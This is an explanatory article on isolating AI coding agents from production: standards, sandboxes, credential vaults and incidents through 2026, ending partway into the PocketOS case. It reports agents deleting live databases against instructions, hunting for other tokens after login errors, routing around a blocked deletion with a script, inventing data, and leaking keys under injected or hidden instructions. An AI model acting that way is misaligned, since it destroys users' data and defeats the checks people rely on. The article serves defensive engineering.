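# Separating experimental, verification and production environments for AI coding agents

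## Software environments and coding agents: the practice up to 2024

Environment separation is the practice of writing, testing and running software in separate places, so that a mistake in one does not damage the others. Software teams did this long before AI coding agents existed. A coding agent is a language model in a loop that reads files, runs commands and changes code, with little or no step-by-step approval from a person. Separation matters much more now because agents install packages, edit tests and call cloud services, and one developer may run several at once.

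### What an environment is

A running program's environment consists of its code, the data it reads and writes, the credentials it holds, the network it can use and the machines it runs on. People often use the word for the machines alone, which causes a lot of confusion.

In an online shop, for example, the production environment is the one that real customers depend on. It has the real orders table, a key that charges real cards and a public web address. A developer at the shop has a development environment on a laptop, with the same code but invented customers, a payment key that works only in the payment company's test mode, and no public address. If a command empties the orders table on the laptop, the developer loses ten minutes. The same command in production may put the shop out of business.

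Between the two, most teams have a test environment, where they try out changes, and often a staging environment, a near copy of production used for a final check before release. The separation is of little use unless it covers every part of the environment. If someone pastes the live payment key into the test environment to get past an error, a test run can charge real cards, even if the test server has its own machine and name.

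The reasons for keeping production separate are old and ordinary. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Separation of Production and Development Environments (PS-08-020)* (2008), a policy of the US state of Georgia, states that production systems need a stable environment, and that development and test work can modify the live system and so compromise its integrity or availability. A matching standard, the Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments (SS-08-031)*, sets out the rules. Production must be physically separate, on different hardware, or at least logically separate, with different accounts and network rules. Developers may have no access to it, or access only for troubleshooting, with all their activity recorded. Production passwords must differ from those used in development and test. There must also be a controlled procedure, called promotion,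 for moving software from development and test to production.

Ordinary practice gives two more reasons to separate environments. Test systems tend to have weaker security, so real customer data stored in them is at risk of leaking. A test result also applies to the release only if nobody changes the code or the settings after the test.

Continuous integration is the practice of frequently merging small changes into a shared codebase, with a server that builds the software and runs its tests on every change. A virtual machine is a complete computer imitated in software, with its own operating system, and one physical server can host many of them. A container is lighter. It gives a program its own view of the files and the network but shares the core of the operating system with the other containers on the machine, so a flaw in that core can let a program in one container reach another. Either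 can serve as a sandbox, a boundary that limits what a process can access. The operating system can also enforce such a boundary by itself.

A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that a program presents to a service to prove that it may act. The service usually checks the secret without checking who holds it or where the request comes from.

### The written rules

In the United States, the common reference is the Secure Software Development Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST dates the release of the final version 1.1 to 3 February 2022. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022) titles practice PO.5 "Implement and Maintain Secure Environments for Software Development", and counts development, build, test and distribution environments among them. Its first task, PO.5.1, is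 to "Separate and protect each environment involved in software development." The practice covers "internal and external threats", so it addresses insiders as well as intruders.

The task includes examples of how an organisation might carry it out. It can divide its network to restrict traffic between the environments and between them and production. It can also limit internet access to what is necessary, minimise people's direct access to build services, and avoid using production software and services from non-production environments. A companion task, PO.5.2, covers the computers on which developers and testers work. It recommends least privilege, which means giving each user and service only the rights the job needs, and one example goes as far as using dedicated machines on non-production networks for all development tasks.

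None of these examples is binding. Souppaya and colleagues set outcomes and leave the mechanisms to the organisation, so two firms can both satisfy PO.5.1 with very different degrees of separation. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft that NIST opened for comment that December, keeps PO.5.1 unchanged. It also adds a practice, PO.6, whose first task is to update development environments as new threats appear and new tools enter the process.

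The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 27001, is briefer still. Auditors certify companies against this standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC (2022) published its third edition on 25 October 2022. The two bodies sell the text, but a copy on the website of Brunei's finance ministry gives control 8.31 in full: "Development, testing and production environments shall be separated and secured." The control does not specify how far apart the environments should be or how to separate them. Control 8.32 requires changes to information systems to follow change management procedures, and control 5.3 requires organisations to divide conflicting duties between people.

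SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is much more exact but narrower in scope. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Announces SLSA Version 1.0 Release* (2023) introduces it as a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation for software supply chain security. The first version appeared in June 2021, and version 1.0 became final on 19 April 2023. It covers the build, the process that turns source code into a finished package. Its central concept is provenance, a record of who or what built a package, by which process and from which inputs. SLSA's *Build* page for the current version, 1.2, sets out four levels.

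| Build level | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | Provenance exists | Honest mistakes; anyone can forge the record |
| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The build platform is hardened | Tampering during the build |

According to SLSA's *Security levels* page for the earlier version, the L2 build platform runs on dedicated infrastructure, "not an individual's workstation". L3 adds isolation, and the same version's *Producing artifacts* page lists what the platform must guarantee. Overlapping builds must not be able to influence one another, for instance through shared memory. No build may leave anything behind that affects the next one, so the platform creates a fresh environment for each build and discards it afterwards. A build must not be able to add false entries to a cache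 that another build uses; the output must be the same with or without the cache. If the platform opens any service that lets someone steer the build from outside, the provenance must record those interactions.

The remaining guarantee concerns the signing key, the secret the platform uses to digitally sign the provenance. That key "MUST NOT be accessible to the environment running the user-defined build steps". Build steps are commands that the software's developers write. If those commands could read the key, anyone who slipped a line into the build script could sign a false statement that the package came from the official source, and the statement would pass every later check. The platform therefore separates the control plane, which writes and signs the record, from the disposable workspace where the project's commands run. Of all the older rules, this one comes nearest to what people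 would later want for agents, because it makes the record of the work trustworthy without requiring trust in whatever did the work.

The specification states its limits. Level 3 (L3) ensures that "a well-intentioned build runs securely" but does not stop a producer from running a risky one. A build may still call outside services, because the specification leaves a ban on network access during the build to future versions. Provenance also does not measure quality, so a program with a bug that deletes customer records can have flawless L3 provenance. Unit tests that a developer runs on the machine where the code was written are at L0, which provides no guarantees.

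### The developer these rules had in mind

These documents were written with human developers in mind. Souppaya and colleagues call for role-based training and periodic reviews of proficiency, for one leader or leadership team accountable for releases, and for version control that tracks every change "with accountability to the individual account". ISO/IEC controls 6.1 to 6.4 cover background checks on candidates, security duties in the employment contract, regular training, and a disciplinary process for people who break the rules. An early draft of SLSA defined source code as something "directly authored or reviewed by persons", and the top level of the early SLSA scheme required two people to review it. Version 1.0 dropped the source requirements to concentrate on the build, and they returned, as a separate track, only in version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025).

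SLSA Level 2 requires a platform to have some control that keeps its users from tampering with the provenance. SLSA sets no minimum strength for this control because its purpose is to deter users who have something to lose, such as "employees who face risk of getting fired".

None of these rules covers speed, but the mechanisms behind them depend on it. A code owner who reviews every change, an administrator who watches a log of troubleshooting sessions and a change board that approves releases can keep up only if changes arrive at about the rate people produce them. That happens automatically when one person types the commands and another reads them.

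Broad access on a developer's machine was more a habit than a rule. NIST's examples favour least privilege on developers' computers, and SLSA does not allow L2 builds on a workstation. In many teams, though, the developer's laptop held the source code, keys to the code repository, a login to the cloud provider and, often, a production password left over from an emergency. This mostly worked because much of the separation between environments depended on the developer, who knew which terminal window pointed at production, was wary of it, and would ask a colleague before typing anything drastic.

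### How a coding agent works

A coding agent has three parts: a language model, a harness and a machine that runs the commands. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the program that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and records the session. The machine may be the developer's laptop or a remote machine, meaning a server, virtual machine or container elsewhere. Depending on the product, the harness runs on the same machine as the commands or on a different one.

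Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in the shop's code. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the task, the session so far and a list of the tools available, such as "read a file" or "run a command".
2. The model returns text that contains a tool call, here a request to run the test suite.
3. The harness compares the request with its permission settings. Depending on those, it refuses, asks the developer, or passes the command on.
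4. The machine runs the command, with whatever files, network connections and credentials it has.
5. The harness adds the output to the record and calls the model again.

On the next turn, the model may call tools to open the file named in the error message, then edit it, then run the tests again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. Either repairing the code or rewriting the test so that it no longer checks anything would make the test pass. If the agent can write to both files, nothing in the loop itself prevents it from rewriting the test.

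*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, in which an agent has to add a feature to a large code repository, run the tests and propose the change for merging. According to the paper, the harness sequences the steps, validates the outputs and handles failures, and many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing what surrounds the model without changing the model itself. The paper is about getting work done well, but the observation also applies to damage, because the model cannot delete a file by itself. Every effect on the world happens at step 4, through the powers of the machine and the credentials on it.

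The older rules assumed that developers work at human speed. A coding agent can issue commands faster than anyone can read them, and several agents can do so in parallel, so a reviewer either becomes the bottleneck or starts approving without looking. The rules also relied on deterrence, which doesn't work on an agent because it has no job to lose and signs no contract. The person who started the agent and their employer are still responsible for the result, but that helps only if somebody can see what happened in time. If the agent works under the developer's own account, the log meant to provide accountability attributes commands to the developer that the developer never saw.

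The habit of giving developers broad access works worst with coding agents. An agent that runs on a developer's laptop with the developer's rights can use everything the developer can, including an old production password saved there. But it doesn't know which window is connected to which environment unless someone has written that down where the model will read it.

Organisations have given credentials to fast, unaccountable software for as long as there have been scheduled jobs and deployment scripts, which is why many of the older controls are still useful. But a person wrote the commands in a deployment script, and others could review them before it ran. An agent composes its commands as it goes, partly in response to whatever it has just read in a file or an error message, so there is no finished script to review in advance.

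Some of the older rules still work when a coding agent does the developer's job. SLSA's rule that build steps must not have access to the signing key applies equally to steps written by a person or a model. The instruction to "separate and protect each environment" doesn't depend on a human developer either. The safeguards that fail are those the organisation had left to the developer's judgment.

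### Reach and blast radius

A process's reach is everything it can read, change or call from where it runs, through files, the network, credentials and shared services. The blast radius of a failure is the most it can damage, given the reach of whatever failed.

Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent for a weekly sales report. The agent needs a token for the cloud account that holds the shop's databases, and two are available. One can only read the orders table and expires in an hour. Security engineers call this a scoped credential because it covers named actions on named resources, usually for a short time. The other is the administrator's token, which can create and delete anything in the account.

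The agent then mistakes the live database for a leftover copy and sends a command to delete it. With the read-only token, the service rejects the command, the harness records an error, and the loop continues. The worst this token allows is a leak of one table's contents. The developer can reduce that risk with egress control, a rule enforced outside the agent that limits which outside addresses and functions it can contact. With the administrator's token, the service deletes the database, and the blast radius is the whole account: every database, every stored file and, if the shop keeps them in the same account, its backups.

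The model, the task and the mistake are the same in both cases. A more careful model would make the mistake less often, but each mistake could do just as much damage. The blast radius of the administrator's token is the whole account, whether or not anything goes wrong.

Moving the agent to a remote machine keeps it away from the laptop's files, which helps if the laptop holds anything valuable. But if the administrator's token is copied there too, the account is as exposed as before, because the service checks the token and not where it came from.

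One agent or environment can also reach another through a component they share, such as a database, cache, job queue or storage volume. SLSA's rule against planting false entries in a build cache addresses one such case, in which one build can corrupt another through the cache without interacting with it directly.

### Three environments for agents

The division of coding agents' work into three environments comes from practice and has no known founding text. Parts of it go back to the rules above. A change moves from one environment to the next only by promotion.

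The experimental environment is the disposable place where an agent may try anything and whose results count only as proposals.

The verification environment builds and tests proposed code under rules, tests and credentials that the agent cannot change. When people call it "trusted", they mean the checks, not the code.

The production environment is the systems and data that real users depend on.

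## From the laptop to the remote machine, 2025 to spring 2026

Coding agents first spread on developers' own laptops, where the developer approved each risky step. Operating-system sandboxes came next, and then services that ran the agent on a remote machine. The stages overlapped, and one company launched its sandbox and its remote version on the same day. Each stage changed where the agent was confined, but confinement alone doesn't determine which credentials the agent has.

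### Permission prompts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, launched its coding agent Claude Code in 2025. The agent could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. This works if the user can judge each command and keeps paying attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that users' attention lapsed within weeks. They approved about 93% of the prompts, and the more prompts they saw, the less closely they looked at each one.

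Most of what an agent asks to do is harmless, so a 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. A controlled study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is better evidence. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic published the result while arguing for a replacement for prompts. Even so, fatigue would produce this kind of drop in refusals over a session.

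Many users had stopped answering permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. A common rule allows any Python program to run, which in practice allows anything.

The replacement, auto mode, uses a second model to approve actions. This classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions that seem to go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff. It also let through about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but does something the user never authorised.

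That 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, about nine of them misses, and a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed change does not authorise overwriting its history. In the later study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It probably catches more dangerous commands than a tired person would, but it still lets some run.

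Prompts and classifiers also have no control over a command once they have allowed it to start, and better accuracy would not fix this. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, pointed out in July 2026 that an agent is of little use unless it can run code it has just written, and that allowing this lets it run almost anything.

### Sandboxes on the developer's machine

A sandbox limits what a command can do while it runs. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had one early. Alpert (2025), a software engineer writing that September, praised its default setting, which kept commands from using the network or writing outside the project's folder. She reasoned that nobody can give an agent a whole laptop and know exactly what it can access.

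Anthropic followed on 20 October 2025 with *Beyond permission prompts*, which describes a sandbox that uses operating system features to restrict both file and network access. The article explains that both restrictions are necessary because an agent with an open network can send out any key it can read, and an agent that can change any file can alter the system around it to regain network access. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands inside the boundary no longer needed approval.

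The 84% figure measures interruptions. The damage that the remaining commands could do depends on the settings, and the defaults are looser than the word "sandbox" suggests. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands can write only to the project folder but can read almost the whole computer, including the files where developers keep cloud credentials and login keys. Outgoing connections need an approved address, but the filter checks only the domain name, not the traffic. The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the agent's other tools. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it. Administrators can tighten most of these defaults.

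The products also differ in how strong a boundary they use. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, sorts sandboxes by where the boundary lies:

- An operating-system sandbox or a container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine.
- A language runtime confines a program inside the software that interprets it, much as a browser confines a web page.
- A virtual machine has its own kernel. A microVM is a stripped-down one that starts fast enough to create for each task, and cloud providers use microVMs to run code from strangers.

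Prasakis ranks containers below microVMs but does not rank operating-system sandboxes against them, because the ranking depends on the attack. In practice, the parts around the boundary may matter more than the type of boundary. Anthropic uses a container, an operating-system sandbox and a virtual machine in three products. It found these standard components dependable, but the parts it wrote itself failed.

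Harnesses had no common minimum of controls either. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses. The one with the fewest controls limited only the cost and the number of steps, while Codex had policy rules, a model that reviews approvals and a sandbox for each of three operating systems.

### The case for leaving the laptop

In *The Laptop Is the Wrong Place to Run Coding Agents*, written in April 2026, Marek Zaremba-Pike, an engineer at the photo-editing company Photoroom, made an unusually full case for moving agents off the laptop. His argument starts from his team's success with them. The team had already merged hundreds of changes that an agent wrote and a person reviewed. The agent took a ticket, planned the work, wrote code and tests, ran other agents as reviewers and opened the proposed change.

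Zaremba-Pike points out that a developer's laptop holds not only the usual keys and logins but also command history, signed-in browser sessions and connections to the clusters where the company's software runs. An agent on the laptop runs alongside all of it. Permission dialogues protect against this only a little, and the protection weakens over time. The developer approves a few safe actions, then pre-approves the recurring ones, then adds a tool because the agent needs one more thing. The guardrails formally remain, but the agent can now do far more than anyone would have agreed to at the start.

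The large gains at Photoroom came from running ten to fifteen agents at once, each in its own working copy of the code. One agent writes tests while another prepares a database change and a third moves files. The developer switches between them, approving commands, checking plans and trying to remember which agent made which request. Zaremba-Pike says this is impossible to monitor safely and gets more dangerous as it becomes routine, because tired people supervise badly.

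He considers the obvious replies. A company could remove the laptop's access, but even if that were achievable, a person and an agent should still have different permissions. A developer could run one agent at a time and watch it closely, which reduces the risk but gives up much of the productivity that made agents attractive. A company could also decline to use agents for autonomous work, which he accepts as a coherent position. He doesn't think better models would solve the problem, because a more capable agent finds more ways to go wrong, including clever workarounds that are harder to dismiss as mistakes.

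So Photoroom chose remote containers where the agent may do anything. Long jobs no longer tie up the laptop, and the company has one place to put logging, monitoring and policy. Parallel work also becomes easier to supervise.

The account is one company's reasoning and reports no count of incidents before or after the move. The argument about fatigue fits the evidence from Anthropic's testers. The argument about safety needs more than a new location, and Zaremba-Pike also wants limits on credentials, network access, connectors and access to internal systems. He compares three products by the same criteria. All three take the agent off the laptop, but they differ in what it can do from the remote machine. Coder gives a company full control over network and identity, but the company has to host and run it. Anthropic's Managed Agents supplies credentials separately from the machine but ties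 the customer to Anthropic. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex was the quickest to adopt, but its permissions were coarser.

### Five kinds of reach

An agent can reach data and systems through five routes: local files, the network, credentials, shared services, and code it writes that other people and machines later run. Moving the agent to a remote machine affects each route differently.

The move to a remote machine helps most with local files. A new remote machine holds a copy of the project and none of the developer's other projects, saved passwords or browser sessions. Anything the developer copies over to make the tools work reduces this benefit. Brooks points out in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* that containers still need keys for code hosting and other services, which somebody has to forward or mount. Haldar, in *The tension between local and cloud agents*, likes local agents partly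 because they can log in to his other machines with his keys. He writes that reproducing everything he uses them for would be "tantamount to running your entire workstation in the cloud". Files can also be separated without a remote machine. Anthropic's Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine on the user's own computer. The virtual machine can access only the folder the user has chosen and Claude's own settings folder.

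Unless somebody restricts its network access, a remote machine can contact the whole internet, just as the laptop could. It may even have more direct access to valuable systems. Early customers of Managed Agents wanted agents to work on resources inside their private cloud networks, and the first design required them either to connect their network to Anthropic's or to run the harness inside their own.

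Credentials, like the shop's administrator token, work the same from anywhere. Agents also search for them. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens to try. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's code-hosting token to a shared computing cluster, so the credential moved to a remote machine without anyone deciding to move it.

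Shared services, such as a database or a job queue, stay where they were, and the agent reaches them over the network with whatever token it has. The same log records an agent that tried to change the structure of a production database. When a user asked another agent to "cancel my job", it picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to someone else. Scott Logic notes that an isolated agent still needs to write to the code host and the issue tracker to be useful, and that a team can soon end up giving it back most of the privileges the developer had on the laptop. This access is how agents have damaged live systems, as at the software company PocketOS, and how agents working in parallel interfere with each other. Later sections cover both problems.

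The last route is easy to overlook because the agent's code runs on other machines, such as a colleague's laptop, the build server, and finally production. Some files run without anyone intending it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code execute before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the most direct case, a settings file inside a downloaded project could start a command as soon as a developer opened the project in Claude Code. Anthropic fixed all three. Those reports concerned outside attackers, but an agent can also write such a file, and moving the agent to a remote machine does not stop the file from reaching other machines with the rest of the agent's work.

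The developer of the online shop from the previous section wants an agent to improve the weekly sales report, and can run the agent in three ways.

| Kind of reach | Developer's laptop | Remote machine with the developer's keys copied over | Remote machine with scoped credentials and egress control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local files | Every project, saved password and browser session on the laptop | The shop's code and the copied key files | The shop's code only |
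| Network | The internet and the office network | The internet, and any internal network the machine has joined | The code host, the package registry and the orders database |
| Credentials | The administrator's cloud token and the developer's code-hosting login | The same | A token that reads the orders table for an hour, and one that writes to a single branch |
| Shared services | The live database, stored files and backups | The same | The orders table, read-only |
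| Later execution by others | Any branch, including the one that goes live | The same | One branch, whose code does nothing until someone runs it |
| Blast radius | The laptop and the whole cloud account | The whole cloud account | A leak of the orders table, or a bad change that gets past review |

The setup in the middle column is better than the laptop in one row and partly better in another. Almost all of the remaining improvement comes from the token and the network rule, and the developer could apply both to a virtual machine on the laptop.

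An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 supports this reading. A researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but also told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. In 25 runs of the prompt, the agent sent them 24 times. A test of one prompt can't show how often agents leak keys in general, but it does show why safeguards inside the model could not be relied on. They are meant to catch actions that depart from the user's wishes, and here the user had entered the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment would have prevented the leak, by keeping the credential file out of the agent's reach and blocking the transfer at the network regardless of its reason. A remote machine with the same file and an open network would have leaked the keys just as the laptop did.

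The right-hand column also has a weak point, which Anthropic learned of from an outside report. Cowork's virtual machine could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. That service also accepts file uploads from any customer into that customer's own account. Instructions hidden in a document led the agent to upload the user's files to somebody else's account, without breaking out of the virtual machine or violating the network filter's rule.

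Anthropic now treats each entry on a list of approved addresses as a grant of every function available at that address. Access to the code host in the table could therefore mean access to any account on it, including a thief's. Anthropic fixed this by adding a checkpoint that lets a request through only if it carries the token issued to that session. A rule for outbound requests has to cover where a request goes, what it does and on whose behalf.

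### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

Scoped credentials limit what a stolen key can do. Another safeguard is to keep keys out of the sandbox, so that code running there cannot steal them. Anthropic built Managed Agents, its hosted service for long-running agents, around this idea after a first design that kept keys in the sandbox.

In the first design, one container held the harness, the session log and the environment where the agent's code ran. If the container failed, the session was lost. If it froze, engineers had to open it to find out why, but it often held customers' data, so in practice they could not debug it. The container also held credentials. To steal them, an attacker only had to get the agent to read its own environment through prompt injection, which hides instructions in something the agent reads. The attacker could then use the stolen credentials to start new, unrestricted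 sessions.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the redesign, which separates the harness, the session log and the sandbox, so that each can fail or be replaced without the others. The system only ever adds to the log. A task goes through the three parts like this:

1. The harness reads the session log and calls the model. There may be no sandbox yet, and a task that never runs code never needs one.
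2. When the model asks to run a command, the harness has a sandbox created from a standard recipe and sends it the command. It gets text back, just as it would from any other tool.
3. The command runs in the sandbox. It can read whatever is there, but the keys to outside services are in a vault, an encrypted store on the other side of the boundary.
4. When the model wants to use an outside service, the request goes to a proxy, a go-between program, along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching key from the vault, makes the call and passes back the answer. The harness never sees the key either.
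5. The harness writes each event to the session log. If the sandbox dies, the model gets an error message and can try again in a new one. If the harness dies, a new harness reads the log and carries on from the last event.

Speed was a reason as well as security. Because the model can start running before a container exists, the median wait for its first output fell by about 60%.

Anthropic decided that giving the agent narrower tokens was not enough by itself. Unlike the vault, a narrow token relies on a guess about what the agent can't do with it, and that guess gets worse as models improve.

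This design handles code repositories differently. At the start, the system uses the repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox. It also configures the local copy to use the token, so that the agent can send changes back without handling it. Anthropic does not explain what stops a command in the sandbox from reading that token. It explains the remote version of Claude Code, launched in October 2025, more clearly. In that version, the sandbox holds only a scoped credential for use with a proxy outside it. The proxy attaches the real token only after checking the credential and confirming that the change is going to the permitted branch. By June 2026, Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) listed repository tokens among those that Managed Agents keeps in the vault.

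A vault protects a token against theft but not against misuse. If the shop put its administrator's token in the vault and the proxy passed on every request, the agent could still delete the live database without ever seeing the token, because the proxy would attach it to the agent's request. The shop therefore also needs to give the token a narrow scope, so that requests made with it can do little harm.

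### Hidden activity and low uptake

Companies tend to discover late that isolating an agent also hides it from their security software. Many run software on every employee's computer that monitors which programs start, which files they open and where they connect. Corporate security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software could not see what the agent was doing. The agent ran inside a virtual machine, which the software saw as a single program without being able to monitor the activity inside. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

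Remote machines raise the same problem, since software on the laptop can't observe a computer somewhere else. The session log in Managed Agents partly solves it by recording every model call and every tool call with its result, outside the process that runs the agent. But a log of tool calls can show that the agent started a script without showing each file the script opened. If hidden instructions have steered the agent into sending data out through a permitted service, as Anthropic notes, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Photoroom therefore has to build its cleaner place for monitoring after the move.

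Most developers may not have reached these problems yet. Prasakis surveyed 80 people for the SideKernel paper in 2026, and 68 of them used coding agents. Twenty-six of those 68 (38.2%) ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had tried one and stopped, and 35 had never used one. The most common reason among the 35 was that they had never considered it (21 people). Eleven knew of no good option, and nine thought the benefit was not worth the effort. People who had used a sandbox complained most about setting up their tools again, getting network connections to work, and sharing files with the rest of the computer.

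Prasakis ran the survey informally, recruiting through his professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and course channels at Georgia Tech, and he was designing a sandbox of his own at the time. A third of the agent users worked in security, so he expects real use to be well below 38%. But seven of the 35 who had "never" used a sandbox said that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient, so some of them probably had a boundary that the 38% doesn't count. That boundary would depend on the agent's settings, and Claude Code's default settings let a command read the developer's cloud keys.

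## Agents that damaged live systems, July 2025 to September 2026

Between July 2025 and September 2026, developers and companies reported several cases in which an agent deleted or broke into systems that people were using. Some of the agents ran on laptops and others on remote machines. In all but one case, a shared database, a broad credential or an open network connected the agent's workspace to a live system. Several of the agents also had written instructions that should have kept them away from live systems but did not.

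### One database for testing and for customers

Replit hosts the workspace where its users build software, largely by instructing an agent, and also hosts the finished app. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building a commercial app there. The agent worked on Replit's machines, so Lemkin's own computer was not involved.

According to SaaStr, the app's preview and live versions shared a database, so the agent had direct access to production data during development sessions. Lemkin had never imagined that the two versions would share one. He had ordered a code freeze, under which the agent should change nothing, and he repeated such instructions many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. After some queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands against live business data.

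Lemkin announced on 18 July that Replit's agent had deleted the entire database. He seems to have believed the agent's statement that it could not undo the deletion. The Stack, a technology news site, doubted this because Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. An agent's description of what its platform can do is weak evidence, and Briefly's *Replit makes vibe-y promise to prevent vibe coding disasters* reports that this agent had also invented data.

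Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the failure, and within days the company began separating development databases from production ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the beta version, which gave developers a dedicated development database by default. Masad also promised staging environments and a one-click restore.

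Replit's current documentation says the platform separates development from production data through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which holds the address of an app's database. In the workspace and the agent's sessions, this is the development database, and in the published app it is the production database. The agent can write the same code as before, because where the code runs determines which data it changes. If the agent needs to see live data, Replit gives it a continually updated read-only copy, so the only remaining risk is a leak of that data.

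### A role with too many permissions

In mid-December 2025, an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, took one system down for 13 hours. The incident became public two months later. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (Rosner-Uddin, 2026, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*).

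Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role. An AWS role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon added that the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. GeekWire, which compared the two accounts, reports that the region was in mainland China.

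Amazon's post does not describe what Kiro did, so it does not contradict the newspaper's description of the deletion. Both explanations can be true, since an agent can choose a deletion that an overly broad role then allows. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

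The newspaper counted at least two outages at AWS, but Amazon called the claim of a second one entirely false. An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere within Amazon, so the dispute was at least partly about which division it belonged to. Amazon also objected to the word "outage", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

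Amazon's main published change was to require peer review for access to production. Amazon says the same fault could have occurred with any developer tool, or with a person typing the commands. That is probably true, but it also means the role's permissions were too broad before anyone gave it to an agent.

### Two sites in one list

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he explains that the agent ran on his new laptop with permission checks off.

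Both sites depended on Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists everything it has built and may therefore remove. Claude advised Grigorev to give the new site its own Terraform project. He declined because he wanted to reuse the course platform's existing private network. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published on his newsletter alexeyondata, he estimates the saving at $5 to $10 a month.

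The loss then took four steps:

1. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform assumed that nothing existed yet. It planned about a hundred new resources where Grigorev expected five or six, and had started creating them before he stopped it.
2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates and to leave production alone.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, replacing the state file there with the one that listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
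4. The agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, as a simpler way to finish. He let it run, believing that the file listed only duplicates.

The command removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers behind the course platform. This erased two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev expected to restore the previous night's backup, but AWS had deleted the automated backups along with the database. He upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a copy that he could not see from his account. AWS restored the data 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

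Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. But the damage was so large because one state file covered both sites, as well as the development and production versions of the course platform.

Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan himself and runs the commands by hand. He turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage, and made backups that neither Terraform nor the database controls. A nightly job restores the latest backup and queries it to check that it works. He gave the new site a separate Terraform project but kept both sites in one AWS account, because he works alone and did not want the overhead. An agent with that account's credentials could still delete either site by another route.

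He acknowledges this compromise and says that for anything serious, the agent should have no path to production, because it can get around blocks on particular commands. He recalls a post about an agent that, when a deletion command was blocked, wrote and ran a Python script that did the same thing.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 25 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud platform, hosted its systems.

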